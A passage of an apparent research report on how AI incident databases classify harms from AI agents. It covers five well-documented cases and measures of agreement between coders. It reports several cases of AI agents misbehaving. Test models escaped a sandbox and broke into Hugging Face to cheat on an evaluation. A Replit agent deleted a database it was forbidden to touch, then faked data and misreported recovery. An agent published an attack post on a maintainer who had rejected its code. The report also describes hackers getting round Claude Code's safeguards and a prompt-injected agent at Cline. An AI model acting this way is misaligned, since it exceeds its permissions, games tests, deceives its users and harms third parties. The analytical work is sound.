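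The label "Agentic threat actors" appears in the deployer list for at least a dozen incidents, including the intrusions in Taiwan and Thailand and a data breach that an unnamed organisation reported to Spain's data protection authority. The label could mean a person who attacks with agents or an agent that attacks. In these three cases, the summaries describe people or groups using agents, so the label refers to a kind of misuse, but a reader who sees only the label could count it as autonomous behaviour.

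The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system deployers* page covers a much more varied group. It includes the hackers in the Taiwan case, the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing models, and Andrew Bird, whose agent reportedly removed another gym member from a waiting list. It also includes Bruno Lemos, a software engineer whose production database an OpenAI model reportedly deleted. Lemos is both a deployer and a harmed party. The label shows that someone deployed an agent, but not what that person wanted.

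Subtracting incidents labelled "Agentic threat actors" from all incidents with an agent would not reliably separate deliberate attacks from unintended harm, because some older attacks lack that label. For example, the list of "Agentic threat actors" incidents omits the 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Claude Code. That campaign has a deployer label that few other incidents share, "State-linked operator using autonomous AI-enabled intrusion workflows". Subtraction would therefore count it as unintended. A chart of the newer "Agentic threat actors" label would also make attacks with agents seem to begin later than they did.

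According to the guide, merging two names or cleaning up old records can change a total without any new incident. The guide does not require an editor who changes an old record to research its missing system labels.

### One incident, three criminal schemes

These counts give every incident ID the same weight, but the amount of harm recorded under one ID can vary greatly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* page covers an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, a scheme in which North Korean operatives fraudulently obtained remote jobs, and the development and sale of ransomware. The perpetrators in all three cases used Anthropic's Claude models.

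The incident's entry lists four deployers, nine harmed parties and four implicated systems. The names are not linked across the lists, so readers cannot tell from them which deployer used Claude Code or which scheme harmed the hospitals. The machine-generated MIT labels are Human and Intentional. Intentional is correct for all three schemes, but Human leaves out Claude Code's reported role in the extortion campaign, where one of the attached news reports describes it as driving the entire attack chain.

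The editors grouped the schemes by source more than by event. Anthropic (2025) described them as separate case studies in a single report on misuse, and the editors gave the whole report one ID. It also covered a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards, neither of which the incident's summary mentions.

What counts as one incident can change the misuse share considerably. Suppose a database has five accidents and five cases of misuse, including Incident 1201, so the misuse share is 50%. If editors split Incident 1201 into its three schemes, misuse makes up seven of 12 incidents, or 58%. If they also count each of the 17 extorted organisations separately, misuse makes up 23 of 28, or 82%.

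One such decision hardly matters in a database of over a thousand incidents, but a regular difference between how editors group misuse and how they group accidents would matter more. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Editors opened three incident IDs, one for each model, all with the same date and 16 reports each. The disclosure about criminals produced only one incident. Each decision is defensible, but together they lower the misuse share and raise the autonomy share. The contrast is suggestive, but two examples are too few to show that editors do this regularly.

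Under the current guide, an editor would probably split Incident 1201. A coordinated campaign can have one ID if the actors, tools, targets and objective are the same, but editors should usually assign separate IDs when reports document distinct victims or methods. A whole campaign and a single event within it can also each have an ID, which makes individual events easier to find but counts some harm twice. Editors link such records, so a careful analyst can remove the overlap.

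When the same system causes a similar harm in a similar way, the database's editors may file the new event as a variant of the first incident instead of listing it separately. If a coding agent deleted a hundred people's files in the same way, editors who applied this rule strictly could list only one incident. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with widely used language models, where even a small error rate can affect thousands of people.

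### Several taxonomies or one comparable count

The AI Incident Database's editors never intended to produce a single official classification. The database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* explains that it supports several taxonomies because "reasonable parties will have well-founded reasons" for classifying an incident differently. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* similarly tells users to adapt its framework to their own interests and to the limits of their data.

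The argument is persuasive for delegated harm. An engineer investigating the invented flood wants to know why the agent lied, while a prosecutor wants to know what the volunteer expected. A single label would leave out information that one of them needs. Using only one scheme would also make flaws in its definitions harder to notice, because there would be no second set of labels to compare it with.

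The totals from the two sets of labels are not comparable. In CSETv0, 4% of incidents are deliberate or expected, while 42% are intentional under the hosted MIT labels. The two sets use different definitions and cover different incidents, and people coded one while a language model coded the other. Readers cannot tell from the totals alone how much each difference contributes. Anyone comparing the two figures could therefore report a tenfold rise in intentional harm, much of which might come from the change of method.

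The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) is meant to limit this problem. It gives preference to contributors who will keep applying their taxonomy to new incidents, and each taxonomy should ideally map onto other major ones. Categories should also avoid blaming the parties involved. That would complicate a field for who chose the harmful goal, though an editor could still record this information as an allegation.

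The taxonomies' partial coverage of incidents is a bigger problem than the number of taxonomies. All the taxonomies use the same incident IDs, so researchers could take one random sample, including several dozen incidents involving agents, and code it under every taxonomy. They could then see which cases change from deliberate to accidental when only the definition changes.

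## Five incident records in which work had been delegated to an agent

Recoding a random sample would take a research team, but a few well-documented cases show where the labels fit badly. The five records in this section come from the AI Incident Database (AIID). They range from a spying campaign, whose operators intended the harm, to the loss of a database that its owner had told an agent not to touch.

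Only two of the five records, Incidents 1263 and 1152, have MIT labels for entity and intent on their pages, and a language model assigned both sets. For Incidents 1373, 1604 and 1680, a reader has to apply the MIT definitions by hand. This gives the labels that the rules permit, which may differ from those a coder or the language model would choose.

### A spying campaign that used Claude Code (Incident 1263)

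In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to break into organisations in several sectors. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and linked it to the Chinese state. Sharma, writing for PCQuest, points out that no government or independent researcher had publicly confirmed that link. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, puts the number of targets at about 30, in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

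People made the largest decisions. According to TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage*, they selected the targets, found ways around the model's safeguards and oversaw the points at which an attack escalated. Between those points, the agent worked largely by itself. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected login details and sorted through the stolen data.

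The best-known figure about the case is the agent's share of the work, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* puts at 80–90% of "tactical operations". Other accounts changed what the percentage refers to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* page applies it to the intrusions, and TechNadu's article applies it to the attack lifecycle. A lifecycle could include choosing the targets, which people did.

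The 80–90% figure is probably an estimate of effort. It can't be a simple count of actions, because one news report attached to the AIID record describes four to six key human decisions per campaign, and another describes the agent making thousands of requests per second. If Anthropic had counted actions, the agent's share would have been well over 99%. An estimate of effort gives little weight to a decision that is quick to make, such as whom to attack.

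Ars Technica reported that outside researchers questioned the figure, and CyberScoop ran a headline saying that the campaign "still required a ton of human work". Critics had no obvious way to recalculate the figure because the activity had run through Anthropic's own product.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists Anthropic as the developer and gives three names for the deployer, all of which refer to the hackers. Claude Code appears only in the list of systems. The MIT labels are Human and Intentional, and the dispute over autonomy gives little reason to change them. The AIID's copy of the MIT definitions counts "improper use of AI systems" as a human cause. Whether the agent did 90% of the work or half, the hackers chose these victims and wanted them harmed.

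The subdomain label is less convincing. The language model assigned 4.1, which covers disinformation, surveillance and influence, although cyberattacks have their own subdomain. MIT warns that some of the model's labels probably do not match expert consensus, and this may be one of them. The choice of subdomain does not affect the misuse total, because both belong to the domain for malicious actors.

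A more serious problem is that a hacker who typed every command would also be labeled Human and Intentional. Anthropic called the campaign a significant escalation from a case it had identified in June 2025, in which people closely directed the operation. Under the MIT scheme both cases get the same labels, so a chart of those labels could not show hackers handing more of their work to agents, even if all of them did so within a year.

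Some of the attached coverage would also support a different label. The Register's headline presented people as the cause, saying that Chinese spies "told Claude to break into" organisations. ZDNET's headline was that AI no longer just assists cyberattacks and "now it can carry them out", so a coder who followed that wording could defensibly choose AI.

### An agent's attack on a software maintainer (Incident 1373)

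Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026) describes the change as a minor potential performance improvement. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires contributions to come from people. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused the maintainer of bias and "gatekeeping".

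The agent's operator later came forward with an anonymous statement. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, reproduces it. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog about its work. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment and supervised it very little. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five or ten words long, such as "respond how you want". When the agent mentioned a comment from another developer, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first.

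The operator denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up. The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently leaving out a "not". After the agent passed on people's negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. According to The Decoder, it is still unclear why the operator kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

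The agent also worked from a text file that described its personality. The file included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and to push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it. None of the instructions was to attack people, and one was not to be unpleasant. The operator did not know when two of the more combative lines were added. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of its own instructions.

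Shambaugh tried to establish how independent the agent had been. In an earlier post, The Shamblog reported that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break, at regular intervals day and night, and had published its attack eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have typed everything on that schedule, but the operator could still have given a short order at the start or along the way. Nobody outside has the messages between the operator and the agent, so Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations. The labels in the table come from applying the MIT definitions to each explanation by hand.

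| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without the operator's direction | 75% | AI | Intentional by the agent's goal, Unintentional by the operator's |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it and approved | 20% | Human or Other | Intentional |
| A person wrote it, or prompted it in a chat, and posed as an agent | 5% | Human | Intentional |

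Most of the coverage presents the agent as the cause, so the label "AI" best follows the coding rules. But the person who studied the case most closely still puts the chance that someone directed the attack at one in four. A coder who gave that chance more weight could consider the cause ambiguous and choose "Other".

Intent is uncertain even if the operator told the truth. The agent attacked Shambaugh to press him to accept the code, so the attack was an expected outcome of the agent's goal. The operator, by this account, wanted bug fixes and did not expect an attack. Shambaugh thinks the operator may have written the combative lines, and says that in that case the result was predictable, even if unintended. The MIT definitions have no label for harm that a person should have expected but didn't. That may be the most accurate description of this case, and it would fit many careless uses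 of agents.

The AIID names two deployers, the unknown operator and the agent itself. The agent is also in the list of implicated systems, as the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page shows. Listing an agent as its own deployer is odd, because the editors' guide reserves that role for whoever selected, authorised or used a system. It made some sense in February, when nobody knew whether a person stood behind the agent. (A comment from the agent's account claimed that it had deployed itself, but Shambaugh considered the comment too confused to rely on.)

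This makes the deployer list a poor guide to how autonomously an agent acted. Claude Code did most of the work in a spying campaign against some 30 organisations, but it is not listed as a deployer in Incident 1263. MJ Rathbun is listed as a deployer for a blog post. A researcher who searched deployer names for agents would therefore find MJ Rathbun and miss the spying campaign.

### A security test that reached a real company (Incident 1604)

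In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained solutions to the test. OpenAI's staff had asked for attacks and wanted the models to comply, but they had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

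Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. An outside reconstruction attached to the AIID record puts the number of agents at 700. No person could have approved each step at that speed, so the staff influenced the operation through decisions they made beforehand about what to ask for, how to isolate the test and how closely to watch it.

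Some of those decisions look poor. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and OpenAI's first detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. The New York Times reported that two employees had raised security concerns with top executives months earlier, without result. OpenAI also says it was testing the models in settings unlike those of its public products.

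The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* page lists OpenAI as a developer, a deployer and a harmed party. The only other harmed party it lists is Hugging Face, although two articles attached to the record report further victims. Reuters reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of another technology company, Modal Labs, and Wired reported that they had broken into several third-party accounts and services.

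The page shows no MIT labels. Applying the definitions by hand favours AI as the entity, because the agents decided to leave the test environment and break into a real company. A coder working from an article about the employees' warnings could choose Human, because the article presents the company's choices as the cause. The published definition of "Other" also fits, since the harm required both a badly isolated test and agents that took advantage of it.

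Intent again depends on whose goal the coder considers. The agents broke into Hugging Face to do well on the test, so the break-in was Intentional by their goal. It was Unintentional by OpenAI's goal, which was to measure the models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) contains both readings. Its summary describes models that broke in "to cheat on a cybersecurity test", while its explanation of the classification attributes the attack to a malfunction, which successful cheating is only from the point of view of the people running the test.

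The domain taxonomy makes this choice easier. Subdomain 7.1, on AI that pursues its own goals, mentions reward hacking, which is scoring well in ways the designers did not want. Taking the answers from another company is a clear example. Timing is harder to classify because The Atlantic described the group as including one model that OpenAI had not yet released, which implies others were already public. A coder could choose "Pre-deployment" because the harm arose during a developer's test, or "Other" because the agents came from both phases.

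The labels could also have changed within a week. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it didn't know which model was behind the agent. A coder reading that announcement might have assumed that a criminal had sent the agent and chosen Human and Intentional. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own test as the source, which could have moved the break-in from the misuse share to the autonomy share.

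### An outsider's use of Cline's agent (Incident 1680)

Cline makes a coding agent. In December 2025, it gave a different agent, powered by Anthropic's Claude, the job of responding to reported problems in its software. An outsider manipulated that agent and reportedly obtained credentials for publishing Cline's product. On 17 February 2026, someone used such credentials to release an unauthorised version, which installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. OpenClaw is the agent software on which MJ Rathbun ran.

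The harm was small compared with what the attacker could have done. Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, says the release was available for about eight hours and that Cline has more than five million users. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious, withdrew the release and found no evidence that anyone's data had leaked.

Cline wanted the agent only to help with its users' reports. But it had decided to let the agent read messages from strangers and, in Snyk's view, had given it too many permissions. Cline had also received a bug report that would have alerted it to the flaw, and Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, faults the company for not dealing with the report promptly. The outsider decided to exploit the flaw and publish the altered version.

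The agent in incident 1680 decided very little. It followed instructions from the wrong person, and its part ended before the altered software reached any user. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the agents chose both the victim and the means. Both records list "AI agent systems" among the implicated systems, so a count based on that name does not distinguish what the agents did in each case.

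The AIID's lists show that one of the deployers, Cline, was also a victim. Only the summary shows that Cline set up the agent for an honest purpose and that the outsider merely redirected it.

The page shows no MIT labels. Under the definitions, the incident is Human and Intentional if the coder treats the outsider as the main cause, as most accounts do. A coder who started from Willison's criticism could choose Human and Unintentional, because Cline caused the exposure by neglect and didn't expect the result.

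"Other" is also possible. The AIID's copy of the definitions illustrates it with a sentence about the complex software tools behind language models, which "could bring threats" to those models. The coders chose "Other" because the sentence does not specify whether people or AI would exploit the tools. Cline's case also involves a weakness in software tools, but an unauthorised party is known to have published the release, so "Human" is the better label under the AIID's definition. The definition published in *Patterns* covers interaction between people and AI, which makes "Other" easier to justify.

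The domain taxonomy could exclude the case from a count of misuse. Subdomain 2.2, which covers attacks on AI systems, describes the manipulation of Cline's agent well, but it belongs to the domain for privacy and security. A researcher who counted misuse by adding up incidents in the domain for malicious actors might therefore miss an outsider's attack on software used by five million people, while one who counted incidents labelled Human and Intentional would probably include it.

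### A deletion that the user had forbidden (Incident 1152)

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses called SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit. Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

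According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* page, the agent also produced fake data and false test results. It wrongly told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, which delayed the recovery.

Lemkin chose to use the agent on a project with real data, but had forbidden exactly what it did. Replit decided what the agent was able to do. The agent could delete the database during the freeze, so the freeze evidently depended on the agent following instructions. Nobody wanted the harm, and the agent selected the destructive command itself.

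It is less clear why it did so. The agent's own explanation, as reported by Fortune, was that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools, and recommends that developers and deployers keep these for them. The public account of the Replit case relies heavily on Lemkin's social media posts.

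The MIT labels are AI and Unintentional, with subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). They suit the deletion but fit the fake data less well, because inventing records after destroying the real ones may be more than a failure of capability or robustness. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had apparently tried to cover up what it did. If that is right, subdomain 7.1 would describe the behaviour better, since it covers systems that use deception in conflict with their users' goals. But the deletion and the fake data share one incident ID, which has only one label on each axis.

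The OECD's monitor describes the case differently. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse" of the system. Nobody used the system intending to do damage, and the entry records that the agent ignored explicit instructions. By contrast, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) describes people using Claude Code maliciously. Someone who searched the monitor's explanations for "misuse" could count Lemkin's lost database alongside deliberate wrongdoing.

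The AIID lists Replit and its agent as both developers and deployers, and Lemkin only as a harmed party. But on the database's *AI agent systems* page, the editors list two other users as both deployers and harmed parties: Nick Davidov, whose family photos an agent reportedly deleted, and a user called Tassos M, who reportedly lost the contents of an entire drive. Lemkin's position was much the same as theirs, since all three had given an agent a job and lost data.

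The difference may reflect a change in editors' practice. Geoffrey A. Fowler, whose agent reportedly made an unauthorised purchase, is also listed only as harmed. His incident has a lower number than Lemkin's, while Davidov's and Tassos M's have higher ones. A handful of records can't establish a trend, but if editors did start to list users as deployers, a count of private individuals who deploy agents would rise for that reason alone.

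### Different events under the same label

The table lists the labels for the five cases. "Recorded" means the AIID shows the label, and "permitted" means a reader applying the MIT definitions by hand could defend it.

| Incident | What the people running the agent had asked for | Deployers in the AIID | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1263 (GTG-1002) | Break-ins at chosen targets | The hackers, under three names | Human (recorded) | Intentional (recorded) |
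| 1373 (MJ Rathbun) | Bug fixes and a blog | The agent and its unknown operator | AI, Human or Other (permitted) | Intentional, Unintentional or Other (permitted) |
| 1604 (Hugging Face) | Attacks inside a closed test | OpenAI and a general name for deployers of agents | AI, Human or Other (permitted) | Intentional, Unintentional or Other (permitted) |
| 1680 (Cline) | Replies to users' reports | Cline, the attacker and a general name for deployers of agents | Human or Other (permitted) | Intentional, Unintentional or Other (permitted) |
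| 1152 (Replit) | No changes without permission | Replit and its agent, under several names | AI (recorded) | Unintentional (recorded) |

Between one and three of the five cases can count as Human and Intentional, depending on how a coder treats MJ Rathbun and Cline. Between one and three can count as AI. Some of the permitted labels are much more natural than others. Few coders would call the Hugging Face break-in Human, for example. But a coder could move either share from 20% to 60% on the same facts without breaking any rule.

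Coders could agree on every label and still group unlike events together. GTG-1002 and Cline could both be coded Human and Intentional, but GTG-1002's operators ran the agent themselves, while Cline's agent belonged to one of the victims. Banning the hackers' accounts is a remedy for the spying campaign, but it would not have helped Cline, which needed to restrict what its own agent could do. The Replit and Hugging Face cases could both be coded AI and Unintentional, but Replit's agent destroyed data for no apparent benefit, while the agents in the Hugging Face case broke into a company to get a better test score. Backups and a block on destructive commands would have protected Lemkin but would not have kept OpenAI's models inside the test.

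Classifying incidents by entity, intent and timing can miss a difference that matters for safety, even between very similar cases. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system deployers* page lists two incidents in which Anthropic models attacked real companies during security tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 continued across four runs after recognising that its target was probably real (Incident 1627). In the other, an internal research model stopped once it recognised that the system was real (Incident 1629). A developer would want to know which of these its own model would do, but the two incidents could have identical labels for entity, intent and timing.

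Case records can show that a label covers different kinds of event, and one well-documented example is enough for that, but they cannot show how common each kind is. These five cases are worth studying because they are unusually well documented, but for the same reason they should not be treated as typical. Of the 62 reports attached to them, 34 concern GTG-1002, a state-linked spying campaign. The press found that campaign more interesting than a lost database, but press interest is weak evidence of which happens more often.

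At least nine other incidents in the AIID involve agents that deleted or reset users' files or databases, including three on its *Claude Code* page. Lemkin's experience was evidently not isolated, but the records don't show how common such losses are, because nobody knows how many other users restored their files from a backup and never told a journalist.

Incidents during security tests pose a different problem, because the public usually learns of them from the companies involved. Counting the Hugging Face case, at least eight AIID incidents involve agents that acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Three of these come from a single disclosure by Anthropic. Without that disclosure, the AIID might have had only five such incidents, even though agents would still have intruded on three companies' systems.

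## Tests of whether coders agree

A reader who applies the MIT definitions can defend three different entity labels for the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers test how often trained coders disagree in practice by having two or more of them label the same incidents separately, then comparing the labels.

### Exact match and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the exact-match rate, the percentage of cases that two coders label the same way. Suppose two coders label 100 incidents as Human or AI, with these results.

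| | Second coder chose AI | Second coder chose Human |
|---|---|---|
| First coder chose AI | 70 | 10 |
| First coder chose Human | 10 | 10 |

The two coders match on 80 of the 100 incidents, so the exact-match rate is 80%. But each coder chose AI for 80 incidents and Human for 20, and two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would match 68% of the time. Both would choose AI 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would choose Human 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

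Cohen's kappa corrects for these lucky matches. *SoK* (2026), a study of cybersecurity incident response, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. In the example, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, 0.38 counts as "fair". If the coders had used both labels equally often and still matched on 80 incidents, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60, at the top of the "moderate" band. An 80% match is therefore less impressive when one label dominates.

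Some researchers use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that can also handle missing labels. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, used it to compare coders on a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the failure mode, meaning how the AI went wrong. The researchers therefore treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. News reports usually describe the harm, but coders often have to infer the cause. Entity and intent are also judgements about causes, so they may be harder to code than harms too.

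### Why agreement differs from correctness

Two pairs of coders could each report a kappa of 1 even if one pair labels every delegated harm Human and the other labels every one AI. This would happen if the first pair treated whoever gave an agent its job as the cause of whatever it does, while the second treated whoever carried out the harm as the cause. The first pair would label both the charity fraud and the shelter volunteer's invented flood Human, and the second would label both AI.

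*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures of AI systems into six classes. The author and an engineer at Meta separately labelled 20 incidents and agreed on all 20. In two of the incidents, AI systems had invented legal advice or citations. Both incidents fitted the class for invented content as well as the class for legal liability, and both annotators chose legal liability, which describes the consequence. The paper presents the perfect score as strong evidence that the categories are clear enough for experts to apply consistently. That may be true, but anyone who used these labels to count cases of invented content would miss both incidents.

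To check whether labels are correct, researchers need to compare them with something other than a second coder's labels. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, had such a source for self-driving cars in the reports that California requires from companies. They used the AIID to infer which of six phases the incidents had reached, and compared the result with the state's data. Kappa was 0.062, barely better than chance, though experts reading the same data found boundaries between periods that did not show up in the statistics. The study tested trends, not causal labels. For delegated harm, the nearest equivalent to California's data would be the agent's instructions and logs, which outsiders seldom see.

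Where the MIT rules allow both Human and AI as labels, even full logs would not determine which one to use. A high kappa in those cases would show only that the coders share a convention.

### The MIT pilot of June 2026

The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a pilot study to test its tracker's labels, which get no routine human review. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the AIID's raw reports on ten incidents. The incidents included one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the tracker's software and had to ignore anything else they knew about the incidents.

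The two reviewers labelled the incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating. The researchers measured how well eight language models matched the consensus, using the reviewers' rate of agreement before the discussion as a human baseline.

Each incident gets three labels, for entity, intent and timing, so ten incidents produced 30 causal ratings. The pilot combined these into one exact-match score, and every model scored well above the human baseline. The MIT group concluded that the causal taxonomy was the easiest of the five it tested.

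Another explanation is that the baseline was easy to beat. The group suggests that the models did badly on the EU AI Act's risk levels partly because the human baseline for that task was relatively high. By the same reasoning, the models may have beaten the baseline on all the causal labels because those labels are easy for models, or because the two reviewers often disagreed with each other.

The comparison also favours the models, because matching a consensus is easier than matching one other person. Suppose the reviewers agreed on 24 of the 30 ratings (80%), and the consensus used each reviewer's label in three of the six disagreements. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on 27 ratings (90%). A model that matched it on 26 (87%) would exceed the human baseline of 80% but still do worse than either reviewer. The reviewers also have an advantage, since they wrote the consensus. A fairer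 test would compare the model with each person separately, as Mengesha and colleagues did when they checked a tool for searching incident databases.

The MIT group revised its instructions only where models fell well below the human baseline. It therefore tested five clarifications of the EU risk levels but, because of the good result, none of the causal definitions. The pooled score gave the researchers no reason to specify whose intent a coder should judge.

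The group also ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure how often it repeated its answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time on average across the five taxonomies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Repeatable labels make statistics steadier, but they can still be wrong, as they would be if a model always attributed an agent's actions to the user.

### How a combined score can mislead

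Timing is by far the easiest of the three causal labels. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*, no more than a few percent of incidents in any year are pre-deployment, so two coders who chose "Post-deployment" every time, without reading anything, would almost always be right. If they did so for all ten incidents in a sample, their exact-match rate would be 100%, but kappa could not be calculated, because chance agreement would also be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero.

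The table shows what this could do to a combined score. The figures are illustrative and are not the pilot's results.

| Ratings compared | Number | Matches | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causal ratings | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Timing | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Entity and intent | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The 70% is also an average, so the reviewers might have matched on seven incidents for entity and seven for intent, or on all ten for entity and only four for intent. A combined score of 80% is therefore compatible with only 40% agreement on whether anyone intended the harm.

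A count of misuse that includes only incidents labeled both Human and Intentional depends on two labels. The six mismatches in the example would affect three to six incidents, so the reviewers would agree on both labels for only four to seven of the ten.

Ten incidents are also too few to measure agreement precisely. If two reviewers matched on intent in seven of ten incidents, a 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would run from about 40% to 89%. Three labels for each of ten incidents give 30 ratings, but these are less informative than ratings of 30 separate incidents would be, because all three labels for an incident depend on the same reports. A badly written article could cause reviewers to disagree on both entity and intent. The MIT group acknowledges the small sample and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

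Agreement can vary widely between categories even when the average is high. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two researchers coded incidents from the AIID and reached an average alpha of 0.94, but alpha was only 0.43 for AI recruitment. One coder had put automated dismissals of employees in that category, while the other had put them under AI supervision of workers. Both understood the events but disagreed about which category covered them. The paper's results follow the first author's coding, so its figure for recruitment reflects only one coder's view of where those dismissals belong.

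Mengesha and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared how a language model and three people judged which AIID incidents fitted a question about injuries involving autonomous vehicles. On the overall decision, kappa averaged 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people, so the model seemed at least as reliable as the human raters. But on whether the incident involved the right kind of harmful event, kappa was 0.51 between the model and a person and 0.80 between two people. The researchers describe this as a sanity check with very little statistical power. They didn't test labels for entity or intent.

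### RiskNet's larger set of labels

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, has the largest set of expert-checked causal labels among these studies. The team grouped news reports in several languages into incidents and labelled 2,285 of the incidents as a benchmark. A language model proposed the first labels, using up to five news summaries per incident. Two experts then annotated each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts' kappa was 0.74, which counts as "substantial" agreement.

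RiskNet's stated design keeps the three axes of the MIT causal taxonomy but drops "Other" from each, which leaves eight causal types. A coder who thinks the fraudster and the agent caused the charity fraud together has to pick one of them. Removing an option can raise agreement without making the case clearer, since coders who would have chosen "Other" may all choose the same default instead.

The kappa of 0.74 is a single figure for a labelling task that also included domains and levels of risk, so agreement could have been strong on some labels and weak on others. The same could be true of the MIT pilot's causal score.

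The model's first pass may also have raised the experts' agreement. If both experts start from the same suggested labels, they will agree wherever neither makes a change. If the suggestions were half Human and half AI, and each expert reversed a random 10% without reading the reports, the experts would still match on 82% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.64, which also counts as "substantial". RiskNet's experts followed detailed guidelines and surely did better than that. But the example shows that a kappa measured after a shared first pass is weaker evidence of the experts' own judgement than one measured when they start from a blank form.

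RiskNet reports separate results for entity, intent and timing when it compares language models' labels with the experts' final labels. The ranges below cover five versions of three models, two of which the team had trained further on RiskNet's examples.

| Label | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.65–0.82 | 0.28–0.54 |
| Intent | 0.71–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Timing | 0.91–0.94 | 0.32–0.58 |

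Accuracy is the share of incidents for which the model chose the experts' label. F1 combines two other measures. Precision is the share of a model's uses of a label that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. For each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers often average F1 across labels, giving each label equal weight however rare it is. Suppose 94 of 100 incidents are post-deployment and a model gives that label to all 100. Its accuracy is 94%. Its F1 is 0.97 for post-deployment and zero for pre-deployment, since it found none of those cases, so the average is 0.48. High accuracy with a low average F1 is a sign that a model handles the common label well but misses the rare ones.

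The timing scores give another clue about "Other". If there were a third timing label and the model in the example also missed it, the model's average F1 would fall to 0.32. Four of RiskNet's five model versions score between 0.32 and 0.34 on timing. If RiskNet averages F1 in this way, two labels could not produce such low scores at that level of accuracy, so a third label probably appeared in the experts' annotations or the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues also mention incidents assigned to "Other" in their advice to users, although the stated design has no such causal type. Anyone counting delegated harm in RiskNet would need to find out how it handled the shared cases.

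These results also show how averaging agreement across labels can mislead. The model version that did worst on entity (who caused the harm) matched the experts on 65% of entity labels, 71% of intent labels and 93% of timing labels. Its average is 76%, 11 points higher than its agreement on entity.

Training on RiskNet's examples improved models' agreement with the experts most on entity labels. Models given only written instructions matched the experts on about two-thirds of these labels, while trained models matched on 80–82%. Agreement on intent improved less, and agreement on timing hardly improved. The experts may have followed conventions about who counts as the cause that the instructions did not fully convey, and the models may have learned these from the examples. If so, some of the improvement comes from imitating the experts' conventions, whether or not those conventions are good.

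### A test for delegated harm

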